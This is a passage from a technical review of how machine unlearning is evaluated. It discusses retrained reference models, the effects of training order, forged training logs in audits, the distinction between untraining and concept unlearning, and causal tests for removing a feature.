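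KL-reversion is now in the same group as the methods it had outperformed, which weakens the case for restoration as an unlearning method. Restoring the earlier distribution of answers describes the goal well, but a method can do this for three phrasings and leave the fact available in a fourth.

The method that switches off weights has the same targets as KL-reversion but changes the parameters differently. KL-reversion can adjust every parameter slightly, which probably lets it find a change that affects only the sentences in its loss. Removing whole weights is a cruder intervention, so its effects spread to other phrasings and other facts.

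Real facts give similar results. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to forget 25 facts about the Challenger disaster. They count a fact as recalled if the model correctly answers any one of its rephrased questions. After NPO with an earlier set of training questions, the model still recalled 16% of the facts when a question named the disaster and asked for a detail, and 92% when the question gave the detail and asked for the event. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) likewise finds that training a model to forget one form of a fact often leaves other forms intact.

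Peleg and colleagues largely fixed this for NPO by adding reversed questions to the training data, which cut the figure for reversed questions from 92% to 0%. The training still included no indirect questions, which describe the disaster without naming it, but the share of facts known from direct and indirect questions together also fell, from 28% to 12%, so the broader training generalised to some extent. Even with the broader training, RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of the forgotten text, left 96% of the facts accessible through reversed questions. After NPO, the model also answered fewer of the retained questions correctly, about 40% compared with 51% before unlearning. Because the facts come from pretraining, there is no retrained model to show how much of that loss was avoidable.

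### How much retrained models differ

Yang and Yeung avoid calling their reference an exact counterfactual. The low-precision arithmetic of modern training isn't fully reproducible, so rebuilding the reference gives a somewhat different model. To measure this variation, they built it three times for one case in each family and compared the loss on individual held-out facts. In the median family, 90% of the differences were at most 0.93 nats, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability.

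Most experiments with language models have only one retrained model, which limits what a comparison can establish. That model is one draw from a distribution, not a unique counterfactual. If an unlearned model is 0.5 nats from this reference on some fact, another retrained model could easily be just as far away.

The main finding holds despite this noise, because the 2.82 nats are an average over 948 scores for individual facts, and random differences between retrainings should mostly cancel out. Judging one model on one fact is harder, since the noise ranged from 0.82 nats in the steadiest family to 2.92 in Qwen. In Qwen models, two correct retrainings can differ on a fact by as much as a typical inadequate model differs from the never-learned level. Three rebuilds per family are very few for estimating a 90th percentile, so these noise figures are themselves uncertain.

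The original model varies too. In Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, each image task began with 75 separately trained original models, and every method ran ten times on each one. Suppose an experimenter trains I original models and unlearns each of them J times. The average score then has the variance

```
(1/I) · ( variance due to training  +  variance due to unlearning / J )
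```

Repeating the unlearning method shrinks only the second term, so an experimenter with one original model cannot reduce the first. One method always gives the same result when it starts from the same model, but its accuracy on the forgotten class had a standard deviation of roughly 21 percentage points across original models. Ten repetitions on a single model would have shown no variation. This version of the method was untuned, so the size of the effect may be unusual. Lanyon and colleagues found that retraining usually varied less than this method did. By their standard, Yang and Yeung's five seeds per model are a modest number, but better than the usual single seed.

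### A certificate that the reference fails

In practice a developer has no reference, because unlearning is supposed to make retraining unnecessary. Yang and Yeung therefore looked for a test that doesn't use one. Their first version, a certificate, set three conditions:

- The model shows no sign of knowing F on held-out paraphrases.
- Its loss on R is at most 0.5 nats.
- After learning F again, it returns to within 0.5 nats of the original model on R and on ordinary text.

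The third condition is a *round trip*, in which the model unlearns F and is then taught it again. If unlearning removed only F, this should restore the original model, but any damage to other things should remain.

Only 3 of the 820 unlearned models met all three conditions. Yang and Yeung put the reference through the same test, and it passed in only 1 of the 45 cases, so the low pass rate alone doesn't show that the methods are bad.

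The thresholds caused the low pass rate, so it was uninformative about the methods. The original model, which learned R in full, had a loss on R below 0.5 in only 4 cases, with a median of 1.20. It also failed its own round trip in 31 cases. Training it on F a second time moved it away from its earlier state, and in every family the distance tended to grow with the number of steps. The round trip also puts F after R, and training order can itself matter, as *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) finds. Few studies run this check on their own criteria, though it takes little extra work once a reference exists.

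### The screen for remaining knowledge

The first of the three conditions held up much better. It relies on 16 *probes*, invented facts of the same kind that no model in the study ever learned. For each fact in F and each probe, Yang and Yeung calculate

```
change  =  loss of the unlearned model  −  loss of the base model
```

on held-out paraphrases. If the changes for F are significantly lower than those for the probes, the model still knows something about F, and the screen rejects it. General damage raises the loss on both groups and so doesn't pass for forgetting.

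The calculation closely resembles Lesci and colleagues' difference-in-differences method, and it needs a similar parallel-trends assumption, which is very plausible for unrelated invented facts.

In a final check on held-out phrasings, the screen rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44. It rejected 498 of the 820 unlearned models. However, passing the screen is weaker evidence than failing it. Only 28% of the 322 models that passed were statistically equivalent to the never-learned level within 0.93 nats. The rest may have kept a little of F or forgotten it too thoroughly. A model that merely suppresses its answers can also pass tests that examine only outputs.

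With only four probes, the screen couldn't have rejected any of the 820 models, no matter how much they remembered. Four facts in F and four probes give 70 ways to choose which four of the eight have the lowest changes, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. When the screen tests 20 models at once, the correction for multiple tests requires a p-value of 1/400 or less to reject any of them. With 16 probes there are 4,845 ways to choose the four, so the p-value can be low enough. Adding probes requires no further training, only scoring the models on them.

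### A test based on the reference

Yang and Yeung then replaced the fixed thresholds with ones based on the noise between retrainings for each family of models. In the recalibrated test, a model must pass the screen, come within that noise of the reference on held-out paraphrases of F, and keep any damage to R and on the round trip within the same noise.

The test accepted 38 models across 15 cases and abstained in the other 30, accepting none. Abstaining seems better than always picking the best of 16 models, since all 16 may be bad. The method that switches off weights did best, with 16% of its models accepted. Negation, gradient ascent and NPO had about 4% each, and KL-reversion had none.

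In the 15 cases with a winner, the models chosen by the recalibrated test were on average 0.80 nats from the reference on held-out paraphrases of F. The usual criterion, which chooses the model closest to the reference on trained phrasings, would have led to a distance of 5.17 nats. Yang and Yeung warn that this isn't a fair comparison, because only the recalibrated test selects for closeness on the held-out paraphrases. Even so, a distance of 5.17 nats is a serious problem for the usual criterion.

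I'd put less weight on the number of accepted models. Of the 38, 29 belong to the Qwen family, where the noise is greatest and the test is therefore most lenient. If we apply the strictest family's tolerance to all models, only 4 pass. The recalibrated test also needs a retrained reference model, and several rebuilds of it to measure the noise. The test can help researchers compare methods, but a developer who has the resources to run it could use the retrained model instead.

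### When R gives away the forgotten facts

The invented facts are unrelated to each other by design, so the retained data R doesn't help a model guess the forgotten data F. On TOFU, R does help. The retrained model there has a loss of only 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, compared with about 8 nats on new questions that no model has learned, probably because it learns the style from answers about other authors. The screen tests whether forgotten answers look like never-learned ones, so it rejected all 16 unlearned models with every seed and would have rejected a correctly unlearned model too.

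Yang and Yeung prove, under fairly strong assumptions, that a test without a reference can reliably choose an adequate model only if the tester can work out the reference's loss on F from what they observe. If two situations look the same to the tester but R reveals the forgotten facts in only one of them, no such test can be right in both. The argument resembles the earlier result that unlearning can't succeed in general without access to R, but it concerns evaluation.

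They also varied the overlap directly. In a further experiment they added chains of statements to R from which a model could infer more and more of F, and trained a new reference at each of five levels. The effect of F in the presence of R is then

```
loss of the reference on F  −  loss of the original model on F
```

and it shrinks towards zero as R reveals more. To estimate it without a reference, they gave the base model the relevant statements from R in its prompt and measured its loss on F. The estimates ranked the cases almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97), with an average error of 1.7 nats. That error is too large for setting a precise target, but the method can warn a developer that R gives F away. Of everything in the study, this comes closest to a direct manipulation of the interaction between the two sets.

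### Small models and invented facts

Each set has only four facts, and the models are far smaller than those people use every day. The models also learned F in a brief round of training shortly before unlearning began, whereas a fact from pretraining may appear in thousands of documents, in many wordings and alongside other facts. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) investigates whether a fact is harder to unlearn if a model learned it from several paraphrases or from a longer passage. Yang and Yeung used only three phrasings, so their results can't answer that question.

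The *Hubble* models of Wei and colleagues are closer to real conditions because they are larger and the inserted texts were part of their pretraining data. The researchers tried to remove half of the most frequently inserted book passages and biographies from the largest model while keeping the other half. None of the three methods they tried reached the target, and all of them also damaged the model's knowledge of the texts it was supposed to keep.

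Hubble lacks one of the four cells. It has a model with all the insertions and a model with none, but no model with only the insertions to be kept. The target therefore combines the performance of the model without insertions on the forgotten texts with that of the model with insertions on everything else. This composite is correct only if the inserted texts don't interact. Wei and colleagues checked part of this assumption by training three smaller models, each with the insertions from one domain (copyright, privacy or test questions), and found that they behaved like the model with all three. Biographies and book passages evidently don't interfere much with each other. But when F and R both consist of biographies, the question that matters is whether one biography affects how well a model learns another. Answering it would require a model trained on the retained biographies alone, which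 is the cell that Yang and Yeung were able to fill only at a much smaller scale.

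## How the order of training changes what unlearning does

Yang and Yeung taught every model F before R. The opposite order would have produced different parameters, and the same unlearning method might have had a different effect. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* by training models on identical data in different orders, then making them unlearn the same part of it. The order matters in practice because developers train language models in stages. They first pretrain a model on general text, then train it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or solve mathematical problems.

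The simplest causal graph of training counts the order of examples as random noise. This is reasonable when a program shuffles the data. But a developer chooses the order of whole stages, so the order needs its own node:

```
F ──────┐
R ──────┼──►  parameters  ──►  outputs
order ──┘
```

Yu and colleagues change the training order but keep F and R fixed. Retrain equivalence usually refers only to the set R, which has no order, so it omits one cause of the model's parameters. Under this criterion, two models trained on the same F and R in different orders count as the same case, although they may need different changes to unlearn F.

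### How gradient ascent magnifies a difference

The theoretical part of the study concerns linear regression with more parameters than examples. A model trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, or the other way round. Each stage minimises the squared error plus a penalty for moving away from the parameters that the previous stage produced:

```
‖Xθ − y‖²  +  μ · ‖θ − θ_previous‖²
```

A model with one parameter shows why the order matters. Suppose the parameter starts at 0, the best value for A is 1, the best value for B is 0, and μ = 1. Training on A moves the parameter to 0.5, and training on B then moves it to 0.25. In the reverse order, training on B leaves it at 0, and training on A then moves it to 0.5.

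Let Δ_0 be the difference between the two models' parameters before unlearning. Both models now run gradient ascent on the same k forgotten examples, with step size η. After t steps the difference is

```
Δ_t  =  (I + M)^t · Δ_0        where  M = (2η/k) · X_Fᵀ X_F
```

and X_F contains the inputs of the forgotten examples. Their labels cancel out, because both models train on the same ones. The matrix M acts only on the part of Δ_0 that lies in the span of the forgotten inputs, which is the part that affects predictions on F. Every step multiplies that part by a factor greater than 1 and leaves the rest alone.

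Suppose there is one forgotten example with the label 1, the model's prediction equals its only parameter, and each unlearning step multiplies the error by 1.2. Training in one order gives a prediction of 0.99, and training in the other gives 0.98. After 20 unlearning steps, the errors have grown from 0.01 and 0.02 to 0.38 and 0.77, so the predictions are 0.62 and 0.23. The difference between the models has grown from 0.01 to about 0.38. If the retrained model predicts 0.62, the first model matches it and the second is far off. Whatever the retrained model predicts, at least one of the two models differs from it by more than 0.19.

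Yu and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the data come from continuous distributions, then with probability 1, Δ_0 has a part in the span of F. From some step onwards, the difference between the two models' predictions on a large enough test set grows exponentially. So for any tolerance, after enough steps, at most one of the two models can match the retrained model to within that tolerance.

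The proof shows less about order than it may seem to, because gradient ascent on a squared error also multiplies each model's own error on F, so even a single model eventually diverges from any fixed target. The more useful result is that the difference between the models never shrinks, so no common stopping point can bring them together. Separate stopping points could: in the example, the second model predicts 0.63 after 16 steps, which is close to the target. But choosing when to stop requires knowing the target, and with many forgotten examples, one stopping point won't suit them all. Georgiev and colleagues ran into the same problem when they used SCRUB on images.

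The algebra also doesn't depend on where Δ_0 comes from. Training runs with different random seeds differ, so gradient ascent should magnify this noise too. When Yu and colleagues repeated one experiment with four seeds, the confidence intervals were narrow for the first few unlearning steps and then widened steadily.

### Four orders of the same four datasets

For language models, Yu and colleagues relied on experiments. They fine-tuned three Llama models (1, 8 and 13 billion parameters) and two Qwen models (1.5 and 14 billion) in four stages, each on a different dataset. The three retained datasets contained instruction-following examples, TOFU's facts about invented authors, and worked solutions to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The fourth, used as F, contained 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests. The retained datasets always came in the same order, while F came first, second,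 third or last.

Each model then unlearned F with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO (a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model). The *forget score* is the fall in the average log-probability of the refusal "Sorry, I can not assist you" and 20 rephrasings of it, so a higher score means more forgetting. The table shows the scores for gradient ascent and for two of the SimNPO experiments.

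| | F first | F second | F third | F last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 1B, gradient ascent** | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| **Llama 8B, gradient ascent** | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| **Llama 13B, gradient ascent** | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| **Qwen 1.5B, gradient ascent** | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| **Qwen 14B, gradient ascent** | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |
| **Qwen 1.5B, SimNPO** | 0.74 | 3.56 | 2.94 | 1.89 |
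| **Qwen 14B, SimNPO** | 0.24 | 0.64 | 1.97 | 0.99 |

On Llama 1B, gradient ascent made the refusals roughly 2,700 times less likely when F had come first, but only 1.2 times less likely when F had come last. Yu and colleagues call this the *recency effect*. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the model that had learned F last forgot it least. (The two largest models unlearned at half the learning rate, so the scores aren't comparable across sizes.)

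The two exceptions are the SimNPO rows. Yu and colleagues mention only the one for Qwen 1.5B, and note that its score for F last is still below the average of the four orders. On Qwen 14B, the score for F last is 0.99, slightly above the average and well above the scores for F first and F second. There is no steady trend across the other positions. On Qwen 14B, the model that learned F first also forgot very little.

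When F came last in training, gradient ascent even made the refusals more likely on Qwen 14B. Most of the phrases in the score are rephrasings that the method did not target, so the model may have shifted from the trained wording to similar phrases.

The order can also change which method looks best. On Qwen 14B, gradient ascent causes more forgetting than SimNPO when F comes third, but less when F comes last. On the project page, Yu and colleagues call it unfair to compare unlearning methods without considering the order of training. Most benchmarks start from one original model, so they can't show how the order affects the comparison.

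Yu and colleagues suggest that models trained on F last fit it more closely because the learning rate falls towards the end of training. But in these experiments the learning rate fell at the end of every stage, so the more likely reason seems to be that no training came after F. This would be consistent with Lesci and colleagues' results on recent batches.

A closer fit at the start can't fully explain the effect of training order, because some Llama models with nearly identical starting predictions diverged during unlearning. Yu and colleagues therefore describe the order as a confounding variable that affects both the starting predictions and how unlearning proceeds. This is the standard use of the term when starting predictions are used to predict the speed of forgetting. However, the order affects unlearning only through the model's parameters, so if the parameters were fully known,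 knowing the order would explain nothing more.

### Side effects and the missing comparison

The side effects of unlearning also depended on the order. On the two largest models, the change in GSM8K accuracy differed by more than 20% between orders. In Yu and colleagues' table, accuracy on Llama 13B rose for all four orders, and most when F came last, although they describe the changes on both models as losses. Perhaps these models had started to refuse some mathematics questions, and unlearning the refusals made them answer again. A retrained model would never have learned to refuse, so the gain could be the correct result.

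Comparing the unlearned models with the retrained one would settle this, and Yu and colleagues' own training produced a suitable reference. The retained stages keep the same sequence in all four orders, so all four share one retrained model, which learns instructions, then authors, then mathematics. When F comes last, the checkpoint just before F is that retrained model. Scoring this checkpoint would have shown how far each unlearned model was from the target. Yu and colleagues wanted only to show that the unlearned models differ from one another, which doesn't require a reference.

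If the model was trained on F last, a developer who kept the checkpoint from before F could return to it. Without that checkpoint, gradient ascent usually makes the least progress with this order.

In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to give three responses to each of 40 unsafe requests: a refusal and two differently worded offers of help. They taught the responses in all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to remove one of the offers. Both offers became less likely in the two orders where the model had learned the targeted one first, but only the targeted offer did in the other four.

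Yu and colleagues call the first outcome superficial forgetting, which they consider often undesirable, and the second deep forgetting. Under retrain equivalence, superficial forgetting is the correct outcome here, because the other offer of help was part of R and a model retrained without the targeted wording would still have learned it. Deep forgetting would be over-removal. A developer who wants the model to stop helping with such requests should put both wordings in F.

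### What the result covers

Yu and colleagues limit their claim to *local* methods, which use only gradients computed on F. They exclude methods that use information from R, methods that change the original training to prepare for deletions, and certified procedures with stronger assumptions. The claim therefore covers gradient ascent and plain NPO, but not CaMU, SCRUB, SISA or datamodel matching.

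The paper describes an "impossibility triangle": when training has stages, an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties, which are being local, not needing to know the training history, and achieving retrain equivalence. This claim goes somewhat beyond the proof, which covers gradient ascent in linear regression. The evidence for NPO and SimNPO is experimental. Neither the theorem nor the experiments rule out that a different local method could respond to traces that the training order leaves in the parameters.

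Retrain equivalence is still meaningful for models trained in stages despite this result. Once the order is part of the training procedure, the retrained model is as well defined as before. But an unlearning rule that ignores the procedure fails to reach that model.

### The same parameters from different data

While Yu and colleagues obtained different parameters from the same data, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that different data can give the same parameters. In ordinary training, each step averages the updates from a batch of examples, so a batch with updates of 1 and 5 moves a parameter as far as a batch with updates of 2 and 4.

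Suppose a company must show that it has retrained a model without one person's record. It submits a log that lists every checkpoint and the batch that led from each to the next, and an auditor repeats some of the steps. Thudi and colleagues describe how the company could forge this log by replacing every batch that contained the record with a batch that doesn't contain it but gives almost the same update. The log would then appear to show that the company had unlearned the record, even though every checkpoint, including the final model, was unchanged.

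Forging gets easier as batches get larger, because averages over more examples vary less. For batches of b examples, where σ² is the total variance of the update from a single example, the probability that a batch's update lies at least ε from the mean is at most

```
σ² / (b · ε²)
```

Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000, a random search found substitutes that reproduced the next checkpoint with an error of about 10⁻⁶. When the search was limited to 1,000 of the 60,000 training pictures, the error was still below 10⁻⁴. They conclude that neither the final parameters nor the whole sequence of checkpoints can prove unlearning. Unlearning has to be defined by the procedure, and an outsider has to be able to check that the company followed it.

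Later work suggests that auditors could catch these forgeries. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much rounding errors change the result when someone honestly repeats a training step. The errors of existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger than this variation. Suliman and colleagues also report a proof by Baluta and colleagues that existing attacks can't forge a step exactly, but they consider it unrealistic to demand zero error when the auditor lacks the original hardware. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives an upper bound on the size of the set of examples that could serve as forgeries, and the bound shrinks as the permitted error does.

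Even a perfect forgery would show only that training could have produced the same parameters without the record. It would not show that the record had no effect, because the forger chooses batches to reproduce updates that the record helped to cause. If the record had never been in the data, those updates would not have existed, and random sampling would almost certainly have picked other batches. Unlearning concerns the parameters that training would have produced in that case.

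The (ε, δ) criterion already makes this distinction, because it compares how probable each kind of model is under a fixed training procedure. Thudi and colleagues point out that changing how batches are sampled could make the probabilities agree, but that would be a different procedure. Their claim to have invalidated all existing approximate methods is therefore too strong. Their argument does show that a set of parameters cannot by itself prove unlearning. They accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees if someone verifies which algorithm the company ran.

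To make that possible, they propose *verifiable computation*, which would prove what data went into a calculation. They concede that this isn't enough, because a company could run a genuine calculation on its forged batches. An auditor would also need some control over where the data came from.

### What a target has to specify

For a model trained in stages, "the model trained on R" is an incomplete description. A well-posed target would also have to settle at least these points:

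- the order of the retained stages, including the position of whatever remains of a stage that loses only some of its examples
- whether training skips the steps that used F, or spends them on R so that the total stays the same
- whether the starting values and the order of batches stay as they were in the original run, or vary at random
- what happens to later training data that depend on F

When developers train a model on its own answers, or on people's ratings of them, those answers may contain traces of F if the model had already learned it. F then has a causal effect on R. Retraining on the existing R would keep this effect, and removing it would require generating the later data again.

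Earlier deletions can also change what unlearning does. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) describes an edited model as "an artifact with a history". It reports that the result of removing several concepts from a language model depends on the order of removal, and more strongly when the concepts overlap.

Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, defines a target that settles the first three points. Each training example i gets a number w_i, and the training step on that example is

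```
θ_i  =  θ_(i−1)  −  (1 − w_i) · gradient of the loss on example i
```

In the original run every w_i is 0. Deleting an example sets its w_i to 1, which switches off its step. The starting values, the order and all other random choices stay the same, so this is a counterfactual about one particular run. Gunn contrasts this with methods such as gradient ascent, which do not refer to the training algorithm and will "delete" even data that was not in the training set. Deleting such data should leave the model unchanged.

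Gunn also proposes a way to predict the outputs of this counterfactual model without retraining. During the original training, the method computes and stores compressed information about how the final parameters respond to changes in the w_i. This information includes higher-order terms, so the method can capture interactions between examples that an additive datamodel misses. Halving the permitted error multiplies the computation by about four. The guarantee assumes that outputs respond smoothly enough to changes in the data, which Gunn has checked only in minimal experiments with a very small language model. The method also doesn't produce an unlearned model.

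Methods that use only the model and F also need some preparation of this kind, and *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* estimates how much. One case it covers is a classifier that labels every number above a threshold as positive and sets the threshold at the smallest positive training example. If that example is deleted, the threshold should move to the next smallest, but the classifier doesn't store that value. To handle any deletion of up to m examples accurately, the trained model must in some cases store roughly m times as much information about its training data as the threshold contains.

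## Removing examples, concepts or features

Even a fully specified retrained model satisfies only one kind of request. *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025), a survey commissioned by the European Data Protection Board, lists four things a developer may have to remove: single examples, features such as an applicant's address, whole classes, and everything one client contributed to a jointly trained model. Some people only want a model to stop producing certain outputs. These requests require different interventions.

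| Request | What the intervention sets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| **Forget these examples** | The training data, to R | The model behaves like one trained on R |
| **Forget this concept** | The training data, to everything except examples of the concept | The model behaves like one that never trained on the concept |
| **Stop using this feature** | The feature's value in a record that the model reads | The prediction stays the same |
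| **Stop producing this output** | The output | The output appears rarely enough |

### Circles and stars

In April 2026, Triantafillou and colleagues proposed separate names for forgetting examples and forgetting a concept. They call removing the effect of the given examples *untraining*, and keep *unlearning* for removing the whole concept that those examples illustrate. Let D be all the training data and C all the examples of the concept in D, including any that nobody has put into F. With ≈ for "has nearly the same probability distribution as", the definitions are

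```
untraining:   U(A(D), F, R)  ≈  A(D without F)  =  A(R)

unlearning:   U(A(D), F, R)  ≈  A(D without C)        where F is part of C
```

The names follow a standard distinction in machine learning between training, which reduces the error on a finite set of examples, and learning, which reduces the error on new examples of the same kind. Both formulas describe an intervention on the training data. Unlearning is harder because the procedure receives only F and has to identify the rest of C.

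Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a data set of shapes, all of which the original model classifies correctly. F contains two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still gets the two circles right, because R contains several other circles. It gets the star wrong, because R has few other stars to learn from. If the request was to unlearn "being a circle or a star", the model should get every circle and star wrong, including those in R, and every other shape right. (The illustration assumes that a model can't recognise circles without having trained on any. A real model might manage it after training on ovals.)

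The correct accuracy after unlearning depends on the request. In the invented example, untraining lowers the accuracy on black cats from 0.90 to 0.70. If the concept to be removed is "black cats" and F contains every picture of one, then F and C are the same set and the correct accuracy is again 0.70. If the concept is "cats", the reference model has never trained on a cat, and the correct accuracy is 0.10. A method that lowers the accuracy to 0.10 would then be correct, provided that it does the same for ginger and grey cats, but it would be over-removal if the request covered only the black cat pictures.

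Someone has to name the concept to remove, because the forget set alone doesn't determine it. A picture of a black cat, for example, is also a picture of a cat, a pet and a black animal. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that the forget set doesn't determine a single concept when it contains only some of the concept's examples.

How much untraining changes a model depends on the memorization and cross-influence of the examples in F. If both are low, the model should stay the same. If only memorization is high, the model should get worse only on F. If both are high, it should get worse on other examples too. Triantafillou and colleagues infer that when F contains only examples with low memorization scores, leaving the model unchanged roughly achieves untraining, while unlearning may require a large change.

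That inference can fail for sets of examples, such as two near-identical pictures, where removing both has an effect but removing either one alone does not. Their example of differential privacy is safer, because training with differential privacy limits the effect of every single example. Untraining one example therefore requires no action, though they note that the guarantee weakens as F grows. The same model may still have learned the concept well, so unlearning the concept would take a major change.

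The distinction also explains some results that look like faults in a method. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and co-workers in which methods that worked when F held all the corrupted training examples failed badly when developers had found only some of them. Retraining on R would not solve this problem either, because R still contains the other corrupted examples, so even a method that matched the retrained model perfectly would leave at least some of the damage in place.

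Evaluation also has to change with the request. A membership inference attack on F is a reasonable test of untraining but a poor test of concept removal, because a model may show no trace of the particular examples and still retain the concept. In CaMU's class-removal experiments, untraining and concept removal coincide because F held every training picture of the class. They differ in the later experiment that deleted pictures of one class in stages. CaMU scored far below the retrained model on that class, which is over-removal if the goal was untraining but progress if the goal was to forget the class.

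### Disagreement over the names

Triantafillou and colleagues discuss two objections to introducing new terms. The first is that researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". They reply that nobody has defined these labels, so it's unclear whether they describe a method's input or its result. Giving a method a few examples may change nothing, remove only the effect of those examples, or remove a whole concept. The second objection is that each paper can just state its problem clearly. They answer that common terms would help researchers compare results and choose suitable methods and tests.

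The second objection seems stronger than Triantafillou and colleagues allow. Their formulas already define the tasks, and the terms are in dispute. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a specified set of examples, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, and would give the other tasks names such as suppression, editing or alignment. Readers who see the word "unlearning" therefore still have to look up its definition.

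Yoon and colleagues have a substantive reason for treating concepts separately. F is a list, but the boundary of a concept is a policy decision. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still state that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France? If it must forget Stephen King, does that include film adaptations of his books? The definition of unlearning puts this decision into the set C but does not make it easier. Triantafillou and colleagues call their formula a sketch and exclude general abilities such as detecting edges in pictures, which a model may learn from examples of every kind.

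Untraining isn't always the smaller task, though. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who, without permission, trains a model on mathematical solutions written by another company's model and later has to remove them. The solutions may have taught the model to reason better about mathematics in general. If a model retrained without them lacks that ability, untraining has to remove it too. Checking that the model no longer reproduces the solutions wouldn't show whether the ability remains, so Yoon and colleagues recommend testing the model on new mathematical problems and comparing its results with those of a retrained model.

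### A loan model without the location column

The bank in the loan example predicts defaults from income, credit score, precise location and commuting distance. When a new policy forbids the use of precise location, the bank deletes that column and retrains the model from scratch. But when an applicant moves house, her commuting distance changes, and so does her risk score. Mazhar and Galhotra use this case to show that retraining, the ideal way to remove training examples, isn't enough to remove a feature.

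Their criterion is that the feature has no causal effect on the predictions, whether directly or through other inputs that depend on it. CAFÉ, their test, needs the model's predictions, a causal graph of the inputs that depend on the feature, and data for estimating how they depend on it. It doesn't need the parameters or the original model. For each person in a sample, the test works as follows:

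1. Choose two values of the feature, such as "centre" and "suburb".
2. Set the person's location to each value and recompute every input that depends on it. Commuting distance changes. Income stays fixed, because it's related to location only through a common cause.
3. Get the model's prediction for both versions. The difference is the *total effect*.
4. Change the location again with all other inputs held fixed. This difference is the *direct effect*.
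5. To examine one path, recompute only the inputs along that path and subtract the direct effect.

For a person x and a model M, this gives

```
total(x)   =  M(suburb, dependent inputs recomputed)  −  M(centre, dependent inputs recomputed)

direct(x)  =  M(suburb, other inputs fixed)           −  M(centre, other inputs fixed)

influence  =  average of |total(x)| over the sample
```

In an invented example, the original model adds 3 percentage points of risk for living in the suburb and 0.2 points for each kilometre of commuting. An applicant who works in the centre would commute 5 kilometres from a flat in the centre and 25 from the suburb. The retrained model has no location input, so it puts more weight on distance, at 0.25 points per kilometre.

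| Effect of moving to the suburb, in points | Original model | Retrained without location |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | 3 | 0 |
| **Through commuting distance** | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | 7 | 5 |

Deleting the column removed the direct effect and strengthened the mediated one. For an applicant who works in the suburb, the distances are reversed, and the total effect in the retrained model is −5. CAFÉ averages absolute values because a plain average over these two people would be zero, even though location has an effect for both. The effects along separate paths don't necessarily add up to the total, because paths can share inputs.

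When a developer has computed one input from another, as with commuting distance, the rule for recomputing it is known. Otherwise, CAFÉ estimates the rule from data and keeps whatever is specific to the person. If the rule predicts a commute of 20 kilometres and the person travels 23, CAFÉ includes the extra 3 kilometres in both versions of the person's record. The result approximates a counterfactual about one person's record, whereas untraining involves a counterfactual about the training data.

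### How well the test works

Mazhar and Galhotra tested CAFÉ on Insurance and ALARM, two standard simulated networks with 27 and 37 variables. The rules behind the data are public, so they could calculate the true effects. They used four unlearning methods, including retraining without the feature's column, to make 60 models per network that still depended on the feature. They also made 15 control models that used neither the feature nor anything that depends on it. The table shows the percentage of models each test flagged, first for Insurance, then for ALARM.

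| | Retrained without the column | All 60 models | Controls (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CAFÉ** | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| **Changing only the feature itself** | 0 / 0 | 75 / 75 | 0 / 0 |
| **Back-door adjustment** | 47 / 0 | 50 / 2 | 0 / 7 |
| **Comparing prediction rates between groups** | 27 / 0 | 18 / 0 | 40 / 0 |
| **Guessing the feature from predictions** | 13 / 7 | 27 / 12 | 33 / 13 |

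Part of this follows from the definitions. A test that changes only the deleted input can't find an effect in a model that doesn't read that input. Given the right graph, CAFÉ can't raise a false alarm about a control that reads none of the inputs CAFÉ changes. The comparison with back-door adjustment is more informative because both methods used the same graph. Back-door adjustment estimates an average effect for the population from the values that occur in the data, and on ALARM, two of the feature's three values together appeared in only 15 of 240 test cases. CAFÉ sets the value itself, so rare values matter less.

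A harder test measured how often each check correctly identified which of two features had more influence on a model's predictions. CAFÉ's accuracy was 0.92 on Insurance and 0.93 on ALARM, averaged over the four unlearning methods. Existing checks reached at most 0.71, while guessing would give 0.5.

The correct causal graph is unknown for Adult, a census data set used to predict high incomes. Mazhar and Galhotra supplied only a rough order of the variables, from demographics through education and family status to employment and hours, and let every variable affect all the later ones. CAFÉ estimated that 94% of the influence of sex remained after the model was retrained without the column for sex. Much of it ran through the column for family relationship, where the values "husband" and "wife" clearly indicate sex. For education the figure was 32%, and removing occupation as well lowered it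 only to 27%. These percentages depend on the assumed order and the fitted rules, and there are no known true effects to check them against.

Measuring each path separately also reveals effects that are lost in a single number. In one simulated case, two paths had effects of +0.53 and −0.50 after retraining, so the total was close to zero even though the model still relied heavily on the feature. In another, an unlearning method lowered the overall influence by 30% but raised it from 0.07 to 0.28 in a subgroup where it had been weak.

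### What happens when the graph is wrong

CAFÉ can't discover the causal graph from the predictions, so whoever runs the test has to supply it. Mazhar and Galhotra deliberately introduced errors into the graphs to see how much the results depend on their accuracy.

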